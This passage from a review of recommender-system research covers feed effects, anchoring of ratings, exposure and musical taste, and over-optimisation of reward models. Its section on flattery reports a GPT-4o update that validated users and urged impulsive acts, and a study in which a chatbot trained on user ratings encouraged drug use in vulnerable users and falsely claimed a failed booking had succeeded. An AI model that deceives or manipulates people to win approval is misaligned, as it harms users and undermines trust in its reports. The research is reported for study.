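The boost also changed what the platform recommended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9% higher, up from about 3.9% to 4.1%. The share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

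Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. In their account, the platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data to correct its estimate of their interest. The boosted videos produced that data, and the recommender adjusted.

The random assignment shows that the boost raised use and changed the feed, but not why. The effect is surprisingly large for a change to at most one video in a daily feed of about 400, especially as only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people keener on the platform in general. People who stayed up later may also have seen a different mix because the ranker takes the time of day into account. If the platform was correcting a mistake, its recommendations of celebrity videos should have changed most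 for people whose tastes it had only partly learned. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

The experiment also does not show whether feeds became broader or narrower. The researchers report each category's average share, and some small categories grew while others shrank, but they did not calculate how varied each person's feed was.

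### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparisons and measures are side by side.

| Evidence | Comparison | Within each person | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon simulation | Always or never following recommendations | Little change, or slightly more even | More concentrated on a few items |
| Spotify listening data | Programmed or self-chosen music | Programmed songs more alike | Not measured |
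| Podcast experiment | Personalised or popular suggestions | Less varied categories | Listeners less alike |
| Netflix holdback | Updated or older recommender | More distinct titles | Less concentrated on hits |

The results of the two large experiments, on podcasts and on Netflix, are compatible. A person can watch more distinct titles while keeping to fewer categories, which lowers entropy across categories. The experiments also made different comparisons. Spotify compared personalised suggestions with a list of popular podcasts for people who had never tried podcasts, while Netflix compared two personalised systems for existing members.

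The two experiments found similar effects across people, and neither supports the idea that personalisation makes everyone consume the same things. Their measures differ, though. The Netflix index falls when viewing spreads over more titles, while the podcast measure rises when listeners differ more from one another, which can happen without any change in how popular each category is.

An experiment published in 2019 by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar is harder to reconcile with these results. Holtz and colleagues report that it found the opposite of what they did: introducing a recommender left individual variety unchanged or raised it, while sales as a whole became less diverse. They think the algorithm and setting may explain part of the difference, and that the measures explain another part, because sales figures count products and their own study counted categories. The Amazon simulation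 supports the first explanation, since changing the algorithm was enough to turn a mild concentration of purchases into a severe one.

The evidence that personalisation narrows what each person consumes is strongest when the alternative is a list of popular items. Holtz and colleagues mention an experiment on a news website that also found that personalisation reduced the variety of what each reader consumed. A popular list is a demanding comparison because it mixes subjects that few people would choose together. The answer may be different when the comparison is with life before streaming. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Hannes Datta and others that followed people as they took up music streaming and found that they then listened to more music, and a wider variety of it, than before.

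## Does exposure change taste itself?

Suppose a music service starts recommending flamenco to Anna, and she goes from playing no flamenco to playing ten songs a month. Her taste may have changed, or she may have discovered that flamenco suits the taste she already had. She may also play it because it is at the top of her home page, or out of habit while she cooks. Her play count would be the same in each case, so researchers need other measurements to tell these explanations apart.

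| Possible reason for the extra plays | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| She learned that flamenco suits her | Before she hears any, ask how much she expects to like it and how sure she is |
| It was the easiest thing to play | Stop the recommendations and offer several genres equally prominently |
| She formed a habit | After a break, ask her to rate flamenco as well as choose what to play |
| She likes it more than she used to | Have her rate the same recordings before and after, with no prediction on the screen |

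These tests also need a randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't get the recommendations, because people's habits change anyway. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) notes that people tend to consume narrower content over time even without recommendations. A study that only compared people before and after they used a recommender could wrongly attribute that narrowing to the recommender.

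Asking people what they expect of a film also helps explain why they don't watch it. As *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) points out, someone may avoid a kind of film because she knows she dislikes it or because she isn't sure how good it is. If she is unsure, a recommendation could change what she watches without changing her taste.

### How a predicted rating changes the rating people give

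Some experiments test whether people's stated preferences change when they see a prediction. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films. People's new ratings were highly consistent with their old ones when they saw no prediction, but moved towards the prediction when they saw one, whether it was higher or lower than their old rating.

People who saw a film long ago may be unsure what they thought of it and treat the predicted rating as a hint. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, reduced this problem by asking people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings still shifted towards the predictions they saw, an effect the researchers call anchoring.

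In three laboratory experiments, distorting a recommender's predictions changed the ratings people gave. The effect was linear, so doubling the distortion roughly doubled the change. It also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, which suggests that they weren't just repeating any number they saw.

A person's rating can change without their enjoyment changing. In the cumulative model, ratings depend only on the gaps between the latent score and the cut-points. If a high prediction makes Anna enjoy a programme more and raises its latent score by 0.5, the probability of each rating is the same as if her enjoyment had stayed the same and she had lowered all her cut-points by 0.5. Ratings given with the prediction on the screen can't distinguish these explanations, however many are collected. Her later behaviour could help, for example whether she watches another episode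 offered without a prediction.

The anchoring experiments are therefore good evidence that predictions change what people say they like, but much weaker evidence that predictions change what people enjoy.

### Predictions that contaminate their own training data

The altered rating is a problem in either case, because the service uses it as a label. Cosley and colleagues warn that opinions influenced by recommendations might be less useful for recommending things to other people.

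In an invented example, Anna would rate a film 3 if she saw no prediction, but the service shows her a predicted rating of 4. She moves 30% of the way towards it and gives the film 3.3. The prediction was wrong by 1.0, but the service records an error of only 0.7. A rival model that correctly predicted 3 would appear to be wrong by 0.3, so its measured advantage would shrink from 1.0 to 0.4.

If Anna moved 60% of the way towards the prediction, she would give the film 3.6. The old model would then seem wrong by 0.4 and the accurate rival by 0.6, so the engineers would keep the worse model. With linear anchoring, this happens whenever people move more than halfway.

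The next model also learns from these ratings, and Anna's 3.3 will tend to make it predict too high a rating for people like her. New ratings could gradually correct the mistake. A viewer with the same taste who saw a prediction of 3.3 would give the film 3.09, which is closer to 3. But people rarely rate a film twice, so the older, more distorted ratings can stay in the training data for years.

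This problem adds to the feedback loop in which a service gets data only on the items it shows. Showing people more of the catalogue wouldn't remove the distortion if they still saw predictions before rating. Services can instead ask for ratings on a screen that doesn't show the prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, investigate whether displaying predicted ratings differently can reduce the bias.

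### Learning about a film without a change in taste

A field experiment on MovieLens shows that recommendations can increase viewing considerably even if tastes change little. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed 1,006 users for up to about six months. MovieLens recommends films but doesn't stream them, so putting a film on the home page doesn't make it much easier to watch.

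For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with similar predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each set to each of these groups:

- control films, which the experiment neither asked about nor recommended
- survey films, which could appear in a regular questionnaire, with only a title and poster
- recommended films, which could appear in the questionnaire and among the eight "top picks" on the home page, where users also saw the predicted rating

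Every user had films in all three groups, so differences between users can't explain the results. In the questionnaire, users reported what rating they expected to give each unseen film and how certain they were.

Among sets in which at least one film had appeared in the questionnaire or the top picks, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey films and 3.2% of the recommended films. The 3.2% figure comes from the regression estimates, while the paper's introduction implies 3.0%. Drawing people's attention to a film had little effect on whether they watched it, but recommending it more than doubled the chance that they did.

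People's expectations of the films changed much less. On average, recommendations had no measurable effect on users' certainty or on how close their expected ratings were to the site's predictions. They had some effect on people who had been unsure. The estimates imply that a recommendation moved the most uncertain users' expected ratings about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction. This probably understates the effect, because people who were persuaded by a recommendation to watch the film no longer had an expectation to report.

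Recommending a film also made users more likely to open its details page. The chance was about 1.2% for control films and 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended ones. Users seem to have been checking whether a film suited the taste they already had.

Anchoring could also explain why expectations moved towards the predictions. In their registered plan for the experiment, *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) proposed using certainty to judge between the explanations. If recommendations give people real information, they should make people more certain as well as change the rating they expect. The most uncertain users did become more certain, but only by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weak support for the information explanation.

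Certainty matters because people avoid films they are unsure about. They were about 3 percentage points less likely to watch a film at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest, roughly the same drop as when the expected rating was almost three stars lower. Aridor and colleagues also found some evidence that watching a film makes people more certain about similar ones. People could therefore come to watch a narrower range of films without any change in taste. After several heist films, Anna knows what to expect from another, but she is still unsure whether she would enjoy a musical.

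The experiment doesn't rule out a change in taste, because the researchers didn't ask people to re-rate films they already knew. The users were also unusually experienced, each having rated more than 100 films. People with such settled tastes may be harder to influence than people new to films or to a genre.

### Listening to an unfamiliar genre

Music studies come closer to measuring taste, because participants can hear a genre repeatedly and report how they feel about it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure can itself change how much people like something, which he called the mere exposure effect. Researchers widely accept that familiarity helps form musical preferences, though they disagree about how.

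The participants in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2024) seldom listened to electronic music. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) and *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025), each participant chose a genre to explore.

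| Study | People | Exposure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porcaro and colleagues | 94 analysed of 110 recruited | 20 short sessions in four weeks | Many electronic genres or only trance |
| Liang and Willemsen | 338 finished two sessions, 251 finished all four | Playlists over six weeks | Typical or personalised songs from the genre |
| Nonnemaker and colleagues | 21 finished of 30 who began | 120 songs within 14 days | Gradual or immediate move to the genre |

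None of the studies had a comparison group that went without the new music.

### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues' study lasted 12 weeks, but participants received music only in the middle four. They heard a three-minute mix each weekday, or one hour in total. One group heard 20 kinds of electronic music, including ambient and techno, while the other heard only trance.

To measure openness, the researchers asked people whether they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once every two weeks, and so on up to every day. Each person's score was the number of times they said yes, from 0 to 5. The median was 4 at the start, after the four weeks of music, and a month later. Comparing each person's scores over time gave weak evidence of a rise straight after the music (p = 0.10, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about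 one time in ten). The change a month later was not significant.

The share of people scoring at least 3 rose from about 74% to 84%, but missing answers may explain much of the rise. The published percentages imply that 24 of 94 people scored below 3 at the start and 14 of 86 did at the end. If most of the eight people who didn't answer at the end had started with low scores, the share could have risen this much even if few of the others changed their minds.

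The variety of the music made no measurable difference to openness, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the margin of error allows for a difference of about half a step in either direction. Variety did make people more curious. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened a playlist of the full songs, compared with 9 in the trance group. The varied group also learned more about the genre. At the start, 79% of them disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, but only about half did after the four weeks.

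But they didn't like the music more than the trance group did, and they rated some sessions very badly. Across both groups, people's automatic associations with electronic music, measured by a timed word-sorting test, shifted slightly from positive towards neutral. The study is therefore better evidence that exposure made people curious and informed than that it made them like the music more.

### Checking Spotify listening

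Liang and Willemsen checked what participants told them against their listening behaviour. Before and after the six weeks, they measured how far each person's most-played Spotify tracks were from songs in the genre that person had chosen, using four audio features: energy, positivity, danceability and how acoustic the music sounded.

On average, people's top tracks moved 0.034 closer to the genre, a small but statistically significant change on features that each run from 0 to 1. But the researchers had asked participants to listen to playlists from that genre and saved them to their Spotify accounts, so some of those songs could have entered their top tracks just because participants followed the instructions. Daily Spotify users changed less than occasional users, which fits this explanation, because the playlists would make up less of their listening. Participants had also mostly picked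 genres far from their usual music at the start, and an unusually large distance tends to shrink when measured again.

A stronger result comes from randomly assigning people to start with either songs typical of the genre or songs from the genre that resembled their existing favourites. People's top tracks shifted more if they started with the typical songs. This suggests that what people hear first can affect their later listening, although it still doesn't show whether the change came from liking or habit.

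Participants found later playlists more personalised and more helpful, but not more satisfying. They also listened less, with 86% playing their playlist at least twice in the first period and 55% in the third. Some less engaged people weren't invited to the final two sessions, so those who finished were probably keener than those who started. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tool or something else changed people's Spotify listening.

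### Gradual steps and sudden jumps

Nonnemaker and colleagues tested whether people come to like a new genre more easily if they approach it through music similar to what they already enjoy. Their software links each song to the ten most similar songs, then finds paths through these links from a participant's favourite songs to the chosen genre. Participants heard 20 songs at each of six steps.

One version followed these paths at random. Another learned from likes and dislikes, using a Beta distribution to estimate how much a participant would enjoy each path. Each distribution started as Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.5. A like added 1 to the first parameter and a dislike added 1 to the second, so three likes and one dislike gave Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 4/6, or 0.67. Feedback also counted partly towards paths with similar songs.

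At each step, this version drew a random value from every path's distribution and chose songs from the 20 paths with the highest values. As in Deezer's test with new albums, it therefore sometimes chose uncertain options.

People who moved gradually towards the genre rated their final affinity for it at 4.87 out of 7 on average, while those who jumped straight into it gave 1.94. The group that jumped reported more affinity at first, but it soon fell. Hearing more of the genre seems to have put these people off. Learning from feedback produced slightly higher affinity than following paths at random, but the difference wasn't significant.

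The difference between moving gradually and jumping suddenly is large, but only six people who jumped finished the study, compared with 15 who moved gradually. Some participants worked for the music video company that supplied the data. Nine of the 30 participants dropped out, and if those who disliked the gradual approach were more likely to leave, the final average would make it look better than it was. The researchers also didn't check whether the new affinity lasted after the study.

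Better matching could also explain the result. A path from Anna's favourite songs may lead her to the part of a genre that suits her existing taste, such as quiet flamenco guitar. She would then report liking flamenco more, even if she would have liked those songs just as much on the first day. Participants who moved gradually liked 34% of the songs they heard from the target genre, compared with 12% for those who jumped, but the gradual group may have heard songs that suited them better.

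Liang and Willemsen's results complicate the case for starting with music close to a listener's usual taste. When a genre was far from what listeners usually played, they found typical songs from it more satisfying than personalised ones. These results may differ from Nonnemaker and colleagues' because even Liang and Willemsen's personalised playlists stayed within the new genre, while Nonnemaker and colleagues started outside it.

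These studies suggest that exposure can widen taste as well as narrow it. A recommender that makes Anna fonder of jazz by repeating it might make her fond of flamenco in the same way, or put her off flamenco. But people in two of the studies had decided to explore a genre, whereas a recommender would choose one for them. The studies were also very short, and according to Knight, a taste for a new style can take years to develop.

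## What happens when content is selected or generated to score highly

A model can predict people's ratings of ordinary songs well and still be badly wrong about the song it scores highest. Suppose that

score = true liking + error

and that liking and error are independent, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A song can get the top score because people love it or because the model overrates it, and usually the reason is a bit of both. The table shows what happens on average to the top-scoring song as the catalogue grows.

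| Songs to choose from | Score | True liking | Error | True liking if there is a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −1.9 |

Choosing from 10,000 songs instead of 10 gets people a song they like more, but the error in its predicted score grows just as fast. A test on randomly chosen songs would not reveal this, because their errors average zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions: the share of a high score that reflects true liking is the variance of liking divided by the sum of the variances of liking and error. Here the two variances are equal, so the share is half. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, the share would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

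The last column adds an odd recording effect, found in one song in 1,000, that raises a song's score by 10 and makes people like it 3 points less. A list of ten songs hardly ever includes one with the effect, but a list of 10,000 includes about ten, and one of them has the highest score.

A recommender can correct this kind of mistake once people have heard the song and skipped it. A generative model that makes new songs to maximise the score is harder to correct, because it can keep producing songs that nobody has heard, including kinds that were never in the training data.

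### When selection still helps

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting for ever higher scores raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of true value and light-tailed. Errors are light-tailed when very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, the items with the highest scores end up no better than average, because an enormous score is then almost always the result of an enormous error.

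These results describe what happens in the limit, and quality can fall for a long time as selection gets stronger before it reaches that limit. The errors in the last column of the table are light-tailed, but the top-scoring song out of 10 million would still be slightly worse than average. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores looked light-tailed, which is encouraging, but they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

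Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when selection starts to do harm for questions that have right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few candidates, the higher average matters most and selection helps. With many, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the crossover comes at roughly

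n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, that is about 260 candidates. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it is only about 7.

### Training a generator on predicted ratings

To train a generative model on human judgements, developers first ask people to rate its outputs or choose between pairs of them. They then fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, often with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce high-scoring outputs more often. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the generator unchanged, produces N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

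The reward model has learned from the generator's earlier outputs, so it becomes less reliable as the outputs change. Developers therefore often add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues measured how far this training can go before it backfires. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. As the researchers selected or trained harder for the small models' scores, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

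R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true score would keep rising, as in the first four columns of the table. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping the training early.

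They didn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the distance developers should let the generator move from its starting point grows in proportion to log M. They tested the formula for the gain with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, and it fitted closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

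Other recent work tries to make selection safer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score, so an unfamiliar answer needs a higher score to be chosen. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy kept improving with more candidates, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a method for robot control that picks randomly from 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

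### What image reward models get wrong

Image generators trained to score highly on a reward model can produce faults that the model fails to penalise. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of images in which one had an obvious structural fault. None consistently gave the faulty image a lower score, so a generator can produce such faults and still score well. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes an image-editing model that produced glaring light and unnaturally vivid colours after training on one reward model. Combining several reward models gave more balanced results. Developers also add checks for known problems. For example, some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody asked for, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a check for it.

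Some biases come from the raters. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models inherit people's bias towards attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected than others, possibly because its instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user wants an unconventional image. They took 300 ordinary image descriptions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made an image from each version. The researchers then checked whether reward models, given the rewritten description, scored the image made from it above the image made from the original. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a separate test, the description asked for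 a negative emotion, and the alternative image showed a different emotion.

| Model | Unconventional style | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP learned to match images with text but not to predict what people prefer. Its success suggests that HPSv3 fails because it was trained on preferences, not because the requests are hard to understand. Another reward model, PickScore, did better, choosing correctly 85% of the time.

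HPSv3 also gave lower scores to real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or heavy grain. The researchers compared each of 2,928 such photographs with a clean generated image of the same subject. Even when the description specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15.

Generators trained on such scores have similar trouble. DanceFlux, whose training used an earlier version of HPSv3, generated images from both the ordinary and the unconventional descriptions. About 64% of the time, the image made from the unconventional description matched that description no better than the image made from the ordinary one. DanceFlux could draw happy faces on request but usually failed at angry or frightened ones. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests well and also produces conventionally attractive images,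 so this trouble isn't inevitable.

Developers can reasonably argue that a default style should please most people. Guo and colleagues accept this for users who don't specify a style, but object when the default overrides an explicit request.

### Averaging people who disagree

A reward model can predict the average rating perfectly and still lead a generator to never produce the style that a large minority prefers. Suppose a generator can draw portraits in a polished style or a rough one. Everyone rates the polished style 4 out of 5. For the rough style, 40% of users give a 5 and the other 60% give a 2, so its average is 3.2. The polished style has the higher average and also wins 60% of direct comparisons. A generator that maximises the predicted score will draw every portrait in the polished style.

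A KL penalty weakens this effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 60% of comparisons corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the generator initially produces both styles equally often, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the polished style by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, it produces the polished style 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

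HPSv3's training data left out much of this disagreement before any averaging. According to Guo and colleagues, its developers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and kept only image pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. People who like rough portraits would have had little influence on the result.

Reward models for text also do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely for answers that raters disagreed about, and for answers of similar quality. Part of this drop is to be expected, because answers of similar quality leave less variation for a model to predict, and an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise than an average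 of 25 similar ones.

In the portrait example, giving each person the style they prefer would raise the average rating from 4 to 4.4. This requires a reward model that predicts individual ratings, or a generator that adapts to each user. According to Guo and colleagues, Jin and Chua proposed giving image generators a small add-on for each user, but didn't test it on a large scale or on deliberately unconventional images.

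### Do chatbots give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues argue that language models have become an "Artificial Hivemind" that gives similar answers to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models the same 100 requests, 50 times each, and converted the answers into vectors to measure their similarity. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 (out of a maximum of 1) in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

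*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity of only about 0.11 because they are on different topics. A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains.

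The metaphor of time as a river appeared in 90% of the original answers and 81% of a new set from 15 more recent models. But people have made this comparison since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most came from chatbots.

They also found that rewording the request to ask for startling imagery, or to tell models to avoid the obvious choice, made answers more varied. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

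Neither study shows that training on predicted ratings causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues list it as one possible cause, alongside shared training data and memorisation. The image results are stronger evidence about the cause, because Guo and colleagues compared generators with versions of the same generators trained further on predicted preferences.

### Flattery learned from user ratings

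On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. These ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

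OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked the new version. That trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that no single default personality could suit everyone.

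In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted approval for it, and to agree with even extreme political opinions. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings.

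In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character and gave harmful advice only to them. An invented example shows why training can lead to this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 40% of them and 70% of everyone else, while harmful flattery gets one from 90% of them and 20% of everyone else. A chatbot that is honest with everyone would get a thumbs-up 69.4% of the time, one that flatters everyone 21.4%, and one that flatters only the vulnerable users 70.4%. Training favours the last approach, but a company watching the overall rating would see a rise of only one percentage point over honesty towards everyone.

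This risk applies to personalised rewards as well as chatbots, because a system that can identify which users like rough portraits can also identify which users respond to flattery. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the chatbot usually knows nothing about them.

The safeguards tested worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety training data, even at 75% of the total, made little difference to the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

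The study had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Unlike the recommender in Russell's argument, the chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead. Most of the harmful behaviour appeared when training counted only one or two exchanges, and counting ten made training unstable without clearly increasing the harm.

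## Which preferences should a system serve?

Some simulated users gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot that encouraged their drug use. By their ratings, the chatbot served their preferences, but few people would say it served them well. Collecting more ratings can't settle which preferences should count.

A recommender could try to serve what a person chooses, what she says she wants, what she endorses on reflection, or what she will like after the system has changed her. In an invented example, Anna opens a video service at ten in the evening, and it can offer her four videos. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

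| Video | Chance that she watches it tonight | Her rating in a survey | Her rating when she plans her month | Her rating after six months of similar videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity argument | 60% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Jazz concert | 35% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Guitar lesson | 15% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Poker tournament | 10% | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A system that predicts clicks would show her the argument, and one trained on survey answers, like Meta's, would show her the concert. If she had told the service that she hoped to learn an instrument this year, it might offer the lesson. A system that planned six months ahead might choose poker. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* describes a similar conflict in a man who wants to keep scrolling through X but might not see scrolling as part of a good life.

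Anna's later preferences depend on what the service recommends. If it had recommended flamenco for six months, she might have given flamenco a 5 instead. Aiming to satisfy her future taste therefore doesn't settle what the service should recommend, because she could be satisfied in several possible futures.

### When more viewing means less welfare

People's choices can differ from what they want on reflection, and this can mislead even a company that wants only to make people happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host thinks she loves them and refills the bowl, but she hopes he will take it away.

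In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. The far-sighted self decides whether to visit the service at all. During a visit, she can leave only when the latest video hasn't hooked the impulsive self. The chance that a video hooks the impulsive self is p, which the researchers call its "moreishness". The chance that the far-sighted self still wants more after each video is q. Until she has had enough, each video is worth v to her on average, and after that it is worth nothing. Every video also costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. On average,

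videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the videos she wants to watch, and the terms with p cover those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | Videos per visit | Net value to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
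| Moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Extremely moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 |

Anna goes from five videos to six if the service offers videos that interest her for longer, which benefits her, or videos that are harder to stop watching, which makes her worse off. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which change it has made. If the videos become too hard to stop watching, she expects a visit to leave her worse off, so she stops coming. The company would see viewing climb steadily and then collapse.

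Moreish videos can still be good for her if they are also more enjoyable. If v rises in step with p, from 1.5 when p = 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1, her net value peaks at about 4.0 when p = 0.55. The number of videos she watches keeps rising until p = 0.87, when her net value has fallen back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to find out whether its content is moreish. It can survey people after visits and check whether satisfaction falls as visits get longer. It can also insert breaks, which give people who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want to watch will carry on. Fewer visitors combined with longer visits would also suggest that the content is moreish.

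In the model, the far-sighted self's preferences count as the person's real ones. That is reasonable when someone eats crisps they had planned to avoid, but plans can also be too strict. Anna might plan to spend every evening on guitar lessons, but be right to watch the jazz concert instead.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that compared the real ranking on Twitter (now X) with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the top ten tweets from each person's personalised feed, which Twitter ordered by predicted engagement. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and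 said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

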